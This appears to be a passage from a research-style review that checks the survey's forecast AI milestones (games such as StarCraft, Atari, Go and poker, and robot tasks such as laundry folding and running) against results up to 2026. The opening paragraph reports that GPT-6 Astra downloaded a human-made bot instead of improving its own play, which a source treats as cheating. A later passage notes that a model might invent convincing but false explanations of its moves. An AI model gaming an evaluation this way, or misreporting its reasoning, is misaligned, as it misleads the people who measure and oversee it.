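GPT-6 Astra has tried StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. The Polish technology site Spider's Web reports in *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026) that the model couldn't beat the best bots and downloaded one of the strongest human-made bots instead of improving its own solutions. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, treats this as an attempt to cheat. The contest is only indirect evidence about StarCraft II because beating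 other bots is a different test from beating the best human players.

The closest thing to the video condition is a match that Elon Musk proposed in a different game, League of Legends. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) describes his plan for xAI's Grok 5 to play the best team in 2026, seeing the game only through a camera and with human limits on reaction time and clicking. There seems to be no report that the match took place. The verdict on StarCraft is **not met**.

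### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, players use a slingshot to launch birds at towers of blocks with pigs inside. According to the task's description, beating the best human players at new levels is the goal of a contest held alongside IJCAI, one of the conferences whose authors took the survey. Programs first compete with each other on levels that are new to them, and the best then play against people.

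People were still winning the Angry Birds contests that have published accounts. In 2017 the computer scientist Sebastian Rudolph got the highest human score, and TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* reported that humanity "remains undefeated". In 2018 the program Eagle's Wing beat the University of Bamberg's entry in the final. The university's *BamBirds Flying High* calls the upcoming match against the best human player "even tougher". Levermore still marked the task as not achieved in February 2023, and there seems to be no report of a program winning since.

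Angry Birds is hard for programs because a tiny difference in where a bird hits can change which way a tower falls, and the player has only a few birds. A person can often see that one beam is holding up the roof. In 2023 Cheng Xue and colleagues published a set of Angry Birds levels that test this kind of physical reasoning, and the programs they tried did far worse than people.

However, the Bamberg team were students, and no leading lab seems to have made a serious attempt. Free copies of the game's physics exist, so a lab could let a program practise billions of shots and simulate many more before taking each real one. The verdict is **not met**, but the evidence that AI can't do this is weak.

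### Atari games

Researchers have long tested learning programs on games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The usual benchmark has 57 games. In March 2020 DeepMind announced that Agent57 was the first program to beat the benchmark's human scores on all of them. Those scores come largely from a professional tester who practised each game for about two hours.

Agent57 learnt each game separately from the picture and the score, using the same method every time, so it had no game-specific knowledge. The hardest games for earlier programs were those in which points are rare or arrive long after the action that earned them. Agent57 gave itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and a separate controller adjusted how much it explored and how far ahead it looked. Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reported these scores on five of the hardest games:

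| Game | Professional tester | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 79,716 |
| Skiing (closer to zero is better) | −4,337 | −4,203 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 44,200 |

The verdict is **met**. The task's description cites the 2015 DeepMind paper that introduced the tester's scores, so the researchers answering the question probably had this 57-game benchmark in mind. A strict grader could still object that the Atari 2600 had several hundred games. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because the tester's games lasted at most five minutes and Agent57's could last 30. The extra time helps in games where a player who survives keeps scoring.

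Respondents predicted about 2028 to 2030 for a milestone that AI had arguably reached three years before the survey. Some may not have known about Agent57, and others may have taken "all" literally. Different readings of the task might also explain why the two groups of conference authors gave forecasts 4.5 years apart.

Agent57 needed about 78 billion frames to overtake the human tester on Skiing, which is 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. In 2022 an agent built by Steven Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind beat the human scores on all 57 games with 390 million frames per game, or about 75 days of play.

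#### Learning in 20 minutes

A related task is to beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play, or 72,000 frames. The closest standard test allows 400,000 frames, just under two hours, on each of 26 games. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues reported that their program EfficientZero had a median score of 109% on this test, where 0% is random play and 100% is the professional tester's score. It therefore matched or beat the tester on about half of the games. A 2024 successor raised the median to nearly 130%.

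EfficientZero learns to predict what will happen after each possible action and uses those predictions to plan. This lets it learn more from each minute of real play than a program that only learns which actions led to points.

These programs had more than five times as much practice as the task allows, but they were also compared with a stronger standard than novice play. It is hard to say which difference matters more. People improve a lot in their first few minutes because they already know that ladders are for climbing and keys open doors. A program that begins with random play may spend most of its 20 minutes learning such things.

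A program with some of this knowledge built in can learn much faster. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described one that learnt 90 simple Atari-style games about as quickly as people did. But it received a description of the objects in each game, so it didn't have to find them in the picture.

The verdict is **disputed**, because programs have exceeded the standard the task requires, but with more practice than it allows. Current general models might do better, since the task's wording lets a system learn from other games. But it would be hard to find one without game-specific knowledge, because guides to most Atari games are online and probably in its training text.

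### Unfamiliar games

The next task is to reach a beginner's level at a randomly chosen computer game, possibly a difficult one, in less than ten minutes of game time. The AI is allowed to have trained on other games.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) report the test closest to this wording in *AI GAMESTORE*. They took 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the online shop Steam and had a language model write a simplified version of each, which people then helped correct. The 106 human participants got one two-minute turn at each game they played. Seven AI models also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second so that they could choose their next actions.

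The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This is a geometric mean, so near-zero scores lower it sharply. A model that scores 100% on one game and 1% on another gets 10%, rather than the 50.5% an ordinary average would give. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and scored about 10% to 30% of the human level on most of the rest. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out unexplained rules.

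Those models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are now well out of date. Progress since then on *ARC-AGI-3*, another test with unfamiliar games, has been extremely fast. Chollet (2026) introduced it as a set of abstract, turn-based games that come with no instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The best scores were:

| When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
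| March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% |
| Before late July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from The Decoder and the one for Opus 5 from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The two results for Astra come from set-ups that differ mostly in how much it could remember. In the standard set-up, it carried forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

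The data on human performance is unusually good. ARC Prize, which made the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Each person attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes per game, which matches the survey's limit. With its earlier reasoning available, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level. This is a higher standard than the typical tester, because not everyone finished. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game in which only two of the 12 testers finished every level.

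Even so, these games are a narrow sample. Nothing in them moves until the player acts, and the same action always has the same result. Most commercial games are less predictable, and many require quick reactions. The survey's time limit counts only game time, so a model can think for an hour between moves without exceeding it. But a model that paused a racing game every second would hardly be playing it the way a novice does.

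AI also seems to be better at starting a game than at improving with practice. Epoch AI gave models the rulebook and a list of the cards for the card game Earthborne Rangers and had them play up to 30 times. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. But Epoch AI expects that they did better on their first attempts than many inexperienced people would. The survey's task requires only novice-level play.

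Some critics use a much stricter test. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes an argument that AI should be able to learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that the researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues propose having one model win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store. A model could fail this test and still match a beginner who has played for ten minutes. Both articles came out before Astra's results.

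The verdict is **disputed**. AI can now beat ordinary people at unfamiliar turn-based games, but there is no comparable result for the newest models on real-time games. Rerunning the 100 AI GameStore games with Astra would be a good start toward filling that gap. AI could easily reach this milestone before the forecast date of about 2028 to 2030.

### Go

AI has been better than people at Go for a decade. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, won a series against the program KataGo with a handicap. Live in the Future reports that Shin won 2–1 after placing two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, an advantage worth about 18 points. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the result surprising. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says a handicap was necessary because people can no longer compete with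 the best programs on equal terms.

The survey's Go task requires an AI to beat the best players after training "only on as many games as the best Go players have played". The first two figures below are estimates that Grace and colleagues gave respondents, and the programs' developers reported the others.

| Player | Games | Multiple of Lee Sedol's |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol, whole life | about 50,000 | 1 |
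| AlphaGo | about 100 million | 2,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version (2017) | 4.9 million | 98 |
| KataGo, first main run (2019) | about 4.2 million | 84 |

KataGo probably passed the best human players well before the end of that run, but even a tenth of the games in it would be more than eight times as many as Lee has played. Later versions have trained on far more games, because their developers wanted the strongest possible program and had no reason to limit its training.

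The task may be feasible. KataGo can play almost evenly against the world's best player after giving away two stones, so a much weaker program would be good enough. The task also limits only the number of games, so a lab could use far more computing power on every move than KataGo's developers did and learn more from each game. A program that plays 50,000 games of 200 moves visits ten million positions, and it could explore thousands of possible continuations from each.

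It is unclear how much this would help. A program learns from its own search, and if it evaluates positions poorly, searching deeper may repeat the same mistakes. It may need many complete games to learn which strategies work. Nobody has published an attempt to reach professional strength within the limit, so the verdict is **untested**.

### Poker

The task is to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Its best-known event is the Main Event, a no-limit Texas hold'em tournament with a $10,000 buy-in that now attracts about 10,000 players.

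The best evidence is Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019. Earlier programs had beaten professionals at two-player poker. Pluribus played six-player poker, usually against five professionals who had each won more than $1 million. Over 10,000 hands, it won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, which would be nearly $5 with blinds of $50 and $100. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. Luck matters so much in poker that the standard error was 0.025 big blinds even after a correction for lucky cards, but Pluribus also came out ahead in a further experiment with two well-known professionals.

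Pluribus was also cheap to train. It played against copies of itself for eight days on one server, which would have cost about $150 to rent.

Pluribus started every hand with the same number of chips, but players in a tournament can have very different amounts, and the compulsory bets keep rising. Anyone who loses all their chips is out, so doubling a player's chips less than doubles their value, and a player should sometimes refuse a bet that would win chips on average. Tables at the Main Event also usually seat more than six players.

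These differences would probably reduce Pluribus's advantage, but the standard is lower than it sounds. In a tournament with 10,000 entrants, an average player has a one in 10,000 chance of winning, and a player with ten times that chance would win about once in 1,000 tournaments. "Well enough to win" therefore can't mean likely to win. Amateurs have also won, including the accountant Chris Moneymaker in 2003. The verdict is that the task was **met** four years before the survey. There has been little reason to stage a bigger match since, because professionals now routinely study with poker programs.

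### Explaining a machine's moves

One task requires AI to explain a machine's moves in any computer game the machine can play well, "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman". In February 2023, Levermore already counted this task as achieved.

Explaining a move is easy when the reason for it is a short sequence of moves. Suppose a chess program does not take a free pawn because its search shows that the opponent could then trap its queen in three moves. A language model given this sequence can write "Taking the pawn would lose the queen" and list the moves as proof. Chess websites already offer computer-written comments of this kind.

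Other moves have no such reason. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would choose only one time in 10,000. The benefit was spread over the whole board and took many moves to appear. In poker, Pluribus chose some of its moves partly at random so that opponents couldn't predict them. A true explanation of one bluff would be that Pluribus bluffs in some fraction of similar hands and this was one of them, but a beginner may find that incomplete.

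General models could in principle explain their own moves, but the notes they make while playing aren't written for people to read. According to ARC Prize, one of Astra's plans in ARC-AGI-3 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". A layperson would need a translation. The model could provide one, but it might invent a more convincing reason than the real one.

The survey's wording doesn't rule out invented reasons, because it asks only how an explanation feels to a layperson. Allowing them makes the task much easier and less useful. Lisa Schut and colleagues worked on true explanations in 2023. They extracted ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on related positions. But the grandmasters learnt from example positions, from which a layperson would have learnt little.

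The verdict is **disputed**. AI can explain many moves in familiar games, but the task covers "any computer game", and no one has tested AI's explanations with laypeople across many games. Researchers could do this cheaply by asking beginners to rate explanations of moves from 50 games, and ideally also checking whether the explanations were true.

### When nobody tries

The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that AI can't do a task, and this matters most for games. A lab whose AI beat the best StarCraft II players today would get some good publicity but have no product to sell, and the same researchers could be improving a coding agent instead.

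The lack of a demonstration is stronger evidence that a task is infeasible if somebody would probably have demonstrated a feasible one by now. Suppose someone thinks a task is 60% likely to be feasible. If a feasible task would have had a 90% chance of being demonstrated by now, the lack of a demonstration should reduce that 60% to about 13%. If the chance is only 20% because hardly anyone is interested, it should fall only to about 55%.

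Some neglected games have turned out to be easy for AI to master. People were still winning at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, until an American team's program beat the world's best players, according to Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026), which cites *Nature*. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same program, said it cost a few thousand dollars to train. If a game this difficult needed only one well-designed attempt, the same may be true of Angry Birds.

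The argument against counting such tasks as feasible is that difficulties often appear only when somebody tries. DeepMind had a large budget and help from StarCraft II's developer, but AlphaStar still finished below the best players, even though it used data that the task doesn't allow. Researchers also tend not to publish failures, so the lack of published results may partly reflect attempts that didn't work.

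The case that StarCraft II and Angry Birds are feasible is stronger than the case against. Both allow unlimited practice, and a lab now has far better vision models and more computing power than the teams that came close or competed years ago. Go is much less certain, because the task limits the number of practice games whatever the budget.

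## Folding laundry, building LEGO, wiring a house and running a race

AI has completed only one of the survey's four robot tasks, the race. In April 2026 a two-legged robot ran a half-marathon through Beijing faster than any person ever has. AI has not completed the laundry task, and robots that fold clothes still take about two minutes per garment. Robots are much further from building any LEGO set or wiring a house. The LEGO task has not been completed either, and the wiring task is untested.

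### Five kilometres through a city

The task is for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets. The best evidence comes from two half-marathons in E-Town, a district of Beijing, where robots and people ran the same 21.1 km.

In the first race, in April 2025, one robot fell at the starting line, another lost its head, and only four of 21 finished within the four-hour limit, according to Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025). Tiangong Ultra won in an official time of 2:40:42, according to the Beijing government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). ZME Science reported that it fell once and needed three battery swaps. Human navigators, operators and engineers supported the robots along the course, according to Newsday's *No sweat* (2025).

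More than 100 teams entered the next year. Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). It found its own way around the course, as did about 40% of the robots. People steered the rest by remote control, according to Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* (2026).

A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19 (WYSU, 2026). But the organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, according to Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*. This raised the robot's time to 57:59. The autonomous runners-up took about 51 and 53 minutes.

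The table converts these times to a pace per kilometre. The human half-marathon record is Jacob Kiplimo's, as reported in Flanders-China's *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing* (2026). Berihu Aregawi set the 5 km road record in 2021.

| Runner | Distance | Time | Pace per km | 5 km at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, 2025 | Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 7:37 | 38:05 |
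| Lightning, autonomous, 2026 | Half-marathon | 50:26 | 2:23 | 11:57 |
| Honor robot, remote-controlled, 2026 | Half-marathon | 48:19 | 2:17 | 11:27 |
| Jacob Kiplimo | Half-marathon | 57:20 | 2:43 | 13:35 |
| Berihu Aregawi | 5 km | 12:49 | 2:34 | 12:49 |

Lightning must have run at least one 5 km stretch of the 21 km race faster than the human record. Four 5 km stretches at Aregawi's record pace would take 51:16, which is longer than Lightning took to run the whole race.

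Lightning may have had a running start on that stretch, and robots are slow to get going. But a slow start adds only seconds, and at its average pace Lightning would beat Aregawi by 52 seconds. Robots are also faster over shorter distances. *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reported that Lightning ran 1,500 m in 2:30 at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, almost a minute faster than the human record.

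Falls are a bigger risk. Lightning hit a barricade and fell near the end of the half-marathon, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). It had run far more than 5 km by then, but a similar fall in a short race could make it lose. Batteries should matter less, because a 5 km race would last only about 12 minutes. Tiangong Ultra used four batteries in the 2025 race, or one every 40 minutes, although faster running drains a battery sooner.

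The verdict is **met**. A strict grader could insist on a 5 km race against the fastest people, but even the third-placed robot's pace would cover 5 km in about 12:34. The predicted date was between about 2030 and 2033, so AI was at least four years early. If we count the year of work that a lab is allowed, the task was arguably feasible in April 2025, when the best robot still ran at a slow jogger's pace.

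### Why legs improved before hands

Robots have some physical advantages in running. An electric motor can turn a joint directly and doesn't tire. The Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) says that even the best sprinters slow down in the last 20 m of a 100 m race, while Tiangong Ultra appears to hold its top speed to the end. Its best time for the distance is 8.64 seconds, while the best robot a year earlier took more than 12, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). Better hardware also helped, such as the liquid-cooling system and legs about 95 cm long that Honor gave its robot Lightning, according to PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026).

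Robots are still bad at starting, stopping and reacting to what is in front of them. In one of its record runs, Tiangong Ultra took almost a second to start moving and crashed into a padded wall after the finish. A road race requires little of this, since nearly all of it is steady running.

Running is also much easier to practise in simulation. A robot's legs and the road are rigid, so a computer can predict fairly well what happens when a foot lands. Engineers can simulate thousands of robots at once, reward them for moving fast and staying upright, and transfer the learned behaviour to a real machine. Each stride is much like the last, and the robot can often correct a bad step with the next.

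Cloth changes shape every time the robot touches it, hides parts of itself and tangles. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboFolDeX* that this is why methods that work in simulation or on rigid objects often fail on real clothes. They therefore built their folding test on more than 2,000 hours of data from real robots, though such data is expensive to collect and hard to reuse. When they mixed data on rigid objects with data on clothes, the resulting systems rarely completed a whole fold. Combining data from different robots caused even more trouble, because a movement that works for one arm may be wrong for another.

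Survey respondents seem to have noticed that robots were getting better at running. Grace and colleagues report that, among respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities wording, the typical forecast date for the race was about 3.5 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. The forecast dates for laundry and LEGO each moved by less than a year, which could easily be chance.

### Folding laundry

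For the laundry task, a robot has to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee. Liu and colleagues measured the whole job. Their robot took a garment from a basket, spread it out on a table, folded it and put it on a stack. A single neural network controlled the robot for all four kinds of item, with 30 trials of each:

| Item | Success rate | Average time when successful |
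|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 90% | 2:29 |
| Skirt | 90% | 1:54 |
| Trousers | 100% | 1:48 |
| Towel | 100% | 1:40 |
| Average | 95% | 1:58 |

Thirty successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, so the differences between items may be due to chance. People took over when an earlier version of the robot got stuck, and adding recordings of these interventions to the training data raised the average success rate from 81% to 95%.

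The folds seem to have been neat. Liu and colleagues combine neatness Q, success rate R and time t into a score out of 100:

Score = 35Q + 35R + 30(1 − t/T),

where T is the time limit. All four published scores fit a limit of four minutes and a neatness of about 97%. The trousers, for example, scored 85.5. They earned 35 points for success and 16.5 for speed, which leaves 34 of the 35 points for neatness. The top neatness grade describes a result close to careful human folding, so the robot's quality may be good enough already.

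The robot is too slow. It takes 1 minute 58 seconds per garment, or about 30 garments an hour. A practised person probably folds a T-shirt in 10 to 20 seconds, though this is a rough estimate rather than a measurement. At 20 seconds each, that person would fold 180 an hour. Even if the median employee took a full minute, they would fold 60 an hour.

Robots have not become much faster at folding laundry since 2022, when Yahav Avigal and colleagues reported that their system SpeedFolding folded crumpled garments in under two minutes on average, with a 93% success rate. The newer robot also fetches and stacks the clothes, but robots seem to have improved mostly in what they can fold rather than how fast they fold it.

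Robots fold slowly partly because they usually learn by copying recordings of people steering the robot's arms, and steering is slow. *WARP-RM* (2026) sorted such recordings of T-shirt folding into sets with maximum lengths of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. A robot that copied a typical recording perfectly would still be slower than a shop employee.

Mistakes add more time. The robots in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) sometimes repeated a step after the shirt had already reached the right shape. *FoldNet++* (2026) describes robots that grip a T-shirt in a poor place but can usually recover if they have enough time. Recovering raises the success rate but makes folding slower.

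Flattening the garment probably takes longer than folding it. In a side experiment by Liu and colleagues, a different network took 41 seconds to fold shirts that were already flat, with no failures. But most of the folds got the lowest neatness grade above zero, so part of that speed came from untidy folding.

Tests also cover far fewer kinds of clothing than a shop sells. *ALOE* (2026) used T-shirts in six colours and various sizes. In *χ0* (2026), the robot had three minutes to flatten and fold a T-shirt, but it passed collared shirts to one side for hanging. A shop employee also has to fold jeans, thick jumpers and children's clothes, often in a particular way for display.

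Company videos can make robots look more capable than these trials do. In August 2025, for example, the robotics company Figure posted a video of its humanoid folding towels. The video shows that the robot can succeed, but not how often it fails or how it copes with other items. Dyna Robotics reported that year that its robot had folded napkins for 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. That is strong evidence of reliability, but napkins are much simpler to fold than clothes because they have no sleeves or collars and can't be inside out.

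The verdict is **not met**, mainly because robots are too slow. The predicted date is about 2028 to 2030, and a large improvement by then is plausible because robots can become faster than the people who steer them. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that letting its robots learn from their own attempts had more than doubled their output on some of its hardest tasks.

### Building any LEGO set

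LEGO bricks are rigid, unlike laundry, but a robot has to place them much more precisely. The task is to assemble "any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions" with non-specialised hardware. The robot has to work out from small pictures which bricks to add and where, then find each brick in a pile, turn it the right way up, line it up with the studs and press hard enough to attach it without breaking what it has already built. Many sets also include gears, string or stickers.

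LEGO bricks fit together so tightly that ordinary robot arms have trouble assembling them. Tang, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Eye-in-Finger*, put a small camera in the tip of a specially designed tool so that the robot could see and correct its aim. The robot could then tolerate calibration errors of up to 2 mm, compared with 0.4 mm before. This is a good solution for a factory, but the task rules out specialised hardware such as a tool designed for LEGO.

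Long sequences of steps are difficult even for a very accurate robot. Suppose a LEGO set has 500 pieces and the robot places each one correctly 99% of the time. If it can't repair its mistakes, it will finish less than 1% of sets. To finish more than half, it would need an accuracy of about 99.9% per piece. The largest sets have more than 10,000 pieces.

*JARVIS* (2026), a test unrelated to the voice agent of the same name, comes closest to the task's requirement to follow instructions. A language model reads pictures from a LEGO manual and writes programs to control a simulated robot arm with an ordinary two-fingered gripper. Each of the 50 tasks is a section of a larger build and requires the robot to add between one and 29 bricks. The best of nine models, DeepSeek-V4.1, scored 17.4 out of 100.

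Scores fell quickly as the work got longer. These are the averages for DeepSeek-V4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5:

| Bricks already in place | 1–2 bricks to add | 3–5 bricks to add | 6 or more to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 40.0 | 18.3 | – |
| 30–78 | 30.1 | 17.3 | 10.7 |
| 79 or more | 16.6 | 13.1 | 4.4 |

The scoring is also generous. A brick counts as placed if it ends up within 5 cm of its target, but LEGO studs are only 8 mm apart, so a brick could be six studs out of position and still earn some credit. Models also had trouble reading the manual. In a separate test of planning, Claude Opus 4.5 did best but identified only 65 of the 259 steps correctly. Models rarely recovered from errors. When the researchers disturbed 25 builds, the models' attempts at repair raised the average score by less than half a point.

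Several of these models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably read the pictures much better. Robots would still have to do the physical work, which is hard for them even with bigger bricks and no manual to read. *WorkBenchMark* (Ma, Swoboda and colleagues, 2026) has 400 building tasks with Duplo, LEGO's larger bricks for young children. Networks that turn camera images directly into movements did worse than a system with separate steps for seeing, planning and moving, especially on long builds.

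Robots can already build real LEGO models in more controlled conditions. *Prompt-to-Product* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs a structure from a written request and builds it with two arms. Because the software chooses the design, it can avoid shapes that the robot can't build, but a boxed set may require them. Taking LEGO apart is easier still, because the robot doesn't have to line anything up. The robot in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) pulls structures apart and sorts the bricks by colour.

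The verdict is **not met**. Robots can join bricks, but they are far from using ordinary hands to build any LEGO set from its manual. The predicted date is between about 2030 and 2033.

### Wiring a new house

The wiring task combines the difficulties of the laundry and LEGO tasks, because cable bends unpredictably and its ends have to fit precisely into small terminals. The robot gets a one-sentence request and the information a human electrician would have, such as the house plans, and has to install all the wiring without further human input. The task sets no time limit and, unlike the LEGO task, allows purpose-built machines.

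Robots on building sites mostly repeat one action over a large, flat surface. Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings according to a digital plan, after a worker drives it to the right area. Dusty Robotics makes a small vehicle that prints the positions of walls and pipes on bare floors, and Canvas makes a machine that finishes plasterboard walls. The table compares this kind of work with the main steps in wiring a wooden-framed house.

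| Step | Related work that machines do | What is harder in a house |
|---|---|---|
| Mark where sockets and switches go | Print layouts on floors | Marking narrow upright timbers at the right height |
| Drill holes for the cable | Drill into ceilings | Drilling sideways in the gaps between timbers |
| Pull the cable through and fasten it | Lay cable in fixed positions in factories | Feeding a long cable around corners without damaging it |
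| Strip the wires and connect them | Cut and strip wire in factories | Working inside a small box in the wall |
| Test the circuits | Measure faults electronically | Finding the cause of a fault and repairing it |

The robot also has to carry materials through an unfinished house, climb stairs and work around other people's tools. It usually has to run the cables before the plasterboard goes up and fit the sockets and switches afterwards, so it must recognise when the walls are ready.

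Wiring mistakes are more serious and harder to see than mistakes in the other tasks. A loose connection may work at first and overheat months later behind a finished wall, so a video of the lights coming on would be weak evidence of success. An electrical inspector would have to examine the wiring before the plasterboard covered it and test every circuit at the end.

A lab could make the job easier by using ready-made cables with plug-in connectors, which some commercial buildings already use. The robot would then not have to strip wires or tighten terminal screws, though it would still have to thread the cables through the frame. The task's wording doesn't seem to rule this out, as long as the house is otherwise ordinary.

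Wiring a house is **untested**, because drilling ceilings and printing floor plans are too different from it to show whether AI could do the whole job. A serious attempt would probably fail today, given how much trouble robots have with folding laundry and building LEGO. Respondents predicted 2040, which is 14 years away and the latest date for any of the four robot tasks.

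## Whether the forecasts were too early or too late

AI has met 13 of the 39 tasks. Another 18 are disputed, six are not met and two are untested. The combined forecasts implied that about 12 tasks would be feasible by late 2026, so they look accurate if the disputed tasks count as not met, and much too late if they count as met. Three years is long enough to show that a forecast of 2045 was too late, but not that it was too early.

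### The 39 verdicts

| Task | Predicted date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Met |
| High-school history essay | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Met |
| Angry Birds | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Not met |
| Factoid questions | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Met |
| World Series of Poker | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Met |
| Reading aloud like a voice actor | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Disputed |
| Transcribing accented speech in noise | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Met |
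| Open-ended factual questions | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Disputed |
| Translating popular languages | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Met |
| Grouping unfamiliar kinds of object | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Disputed |
| Imitating a particular artist's songs | by 2028 | Disputed |
| Questions with no settled answer | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Met |
| StarCraft II from video | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Not met |
| Website that takes payments | by 2028 | Disputed |
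| Telephone banking | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Not met |
| Translating speech learnt from films | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Disputed |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Disputed |
| Fine-tuning a language model | by 2028 | Met |
| Video from a new angle | ≈ 2028–2030 | Met |
| US Top 40 song | ≈ 2028–2030 | Disputed |
| Recognising an object from one picture | ≈ 2028–2030 | Disputed |
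| All Atari games | ≈ 2028–2030 | Met |
| Learning to sort longer lists | ≈ 2028–2030 | Disputed |
| Folding laundry | ≈ 2028–2030 | Not met |
| Random new computer game | ≈ 2028–2030 | Disputed |
| Bestselling fiction | about 2030 | Disputed |
| Newly discovered language | ≈ 2030–2033 | Not met |
| Explaining a machine's moves | ≈ 2030–2033 | Disputed |
| Any LEGO set | ≈ 2030–2033 | Not met |
| Putnam competition | ≈ 2030–2033 | Met |
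| 5 km race on two legs | ≈ 2030–2033 | Met |
| Go with as few games as a human | ≈ 2030–2033 | Untested |
| Finding and patching a security flaw | ≈ 2030–2033 | Met |
| Equations of a virtual world | 2035 | Disputed |
| Replicating a machine-learning paper | 2035 | Disputed |
| Wiring a new house | 2040 | Untested |
| Writing a machine-learning paper | 2042 | Disputed |
| Theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Disputed |
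| Famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Disputed |

### How many tasks the forecasts implied

The number of tasks that respondents expected by late 2026 is the sum of the probabilities in their combined forecasts at about three years. Grace and colleagues don't print those probabilities. Anyone could recalculate them from the anonymised answers that AI Impacts has published. A rougher estimate needs only the predicted dates. If each combined forecast follows the simplest gamma curve, the one with shape 1, then a task with a predicted wait of *m* years has a probability of

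F(3) = 1 − 2^(−3/m)

of being feasible after three years.

This formula works well on the two combined forecasts whose early values are public. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines will outperform people at every task. With the 24-year wait to 2047, the formula gives 11% by 2027. For the automation of every occupation, the forecast is 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and the formula gives 10% by 2037. Adamczewski reports that the same two forecasts reach 20% in 2031 and 2051, and the formula gives 21% and 19% for those years. The curves for single tasks may have a different shape, so the results are still estimates.

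For tasks with only approximate dates, the table uses a wait near the middle of the range.

| Predicted date | Tasks | Wait in years | Chance at three years | Expected | Met | Met or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 or earlier | 18 | 4 | 41% | 7.3 | 8 | 15 |
| 2028–2030 | 8 | 6 | 29% | 2.3 | 2 | 7 |
| 2030–2033 | 7 | 8.5 | 22% | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2035–2050 | 6 | 12 to 27 | 7% to 16% | 0.7 | 0 | 5 |
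| All | 39 | – | – | about 12 | 13 | 31 |

Assuming shorter waits within each range would raise the total to about 14, and assuming longer ones would lower it to about 10. Using a curve of shape 2, which rises more slowly at first, would give about 9. The strict count of 13 is close to all of these totals, and the loose count of 31 is far above them.

A lab is allowed a year of work on a task, so the demonstrations so far show what was feasible by about December 2025. This makes the strict count look a little better for AI. The forecasts implied that about eight tasks would be feasible after two years, five fewer than AI has met.

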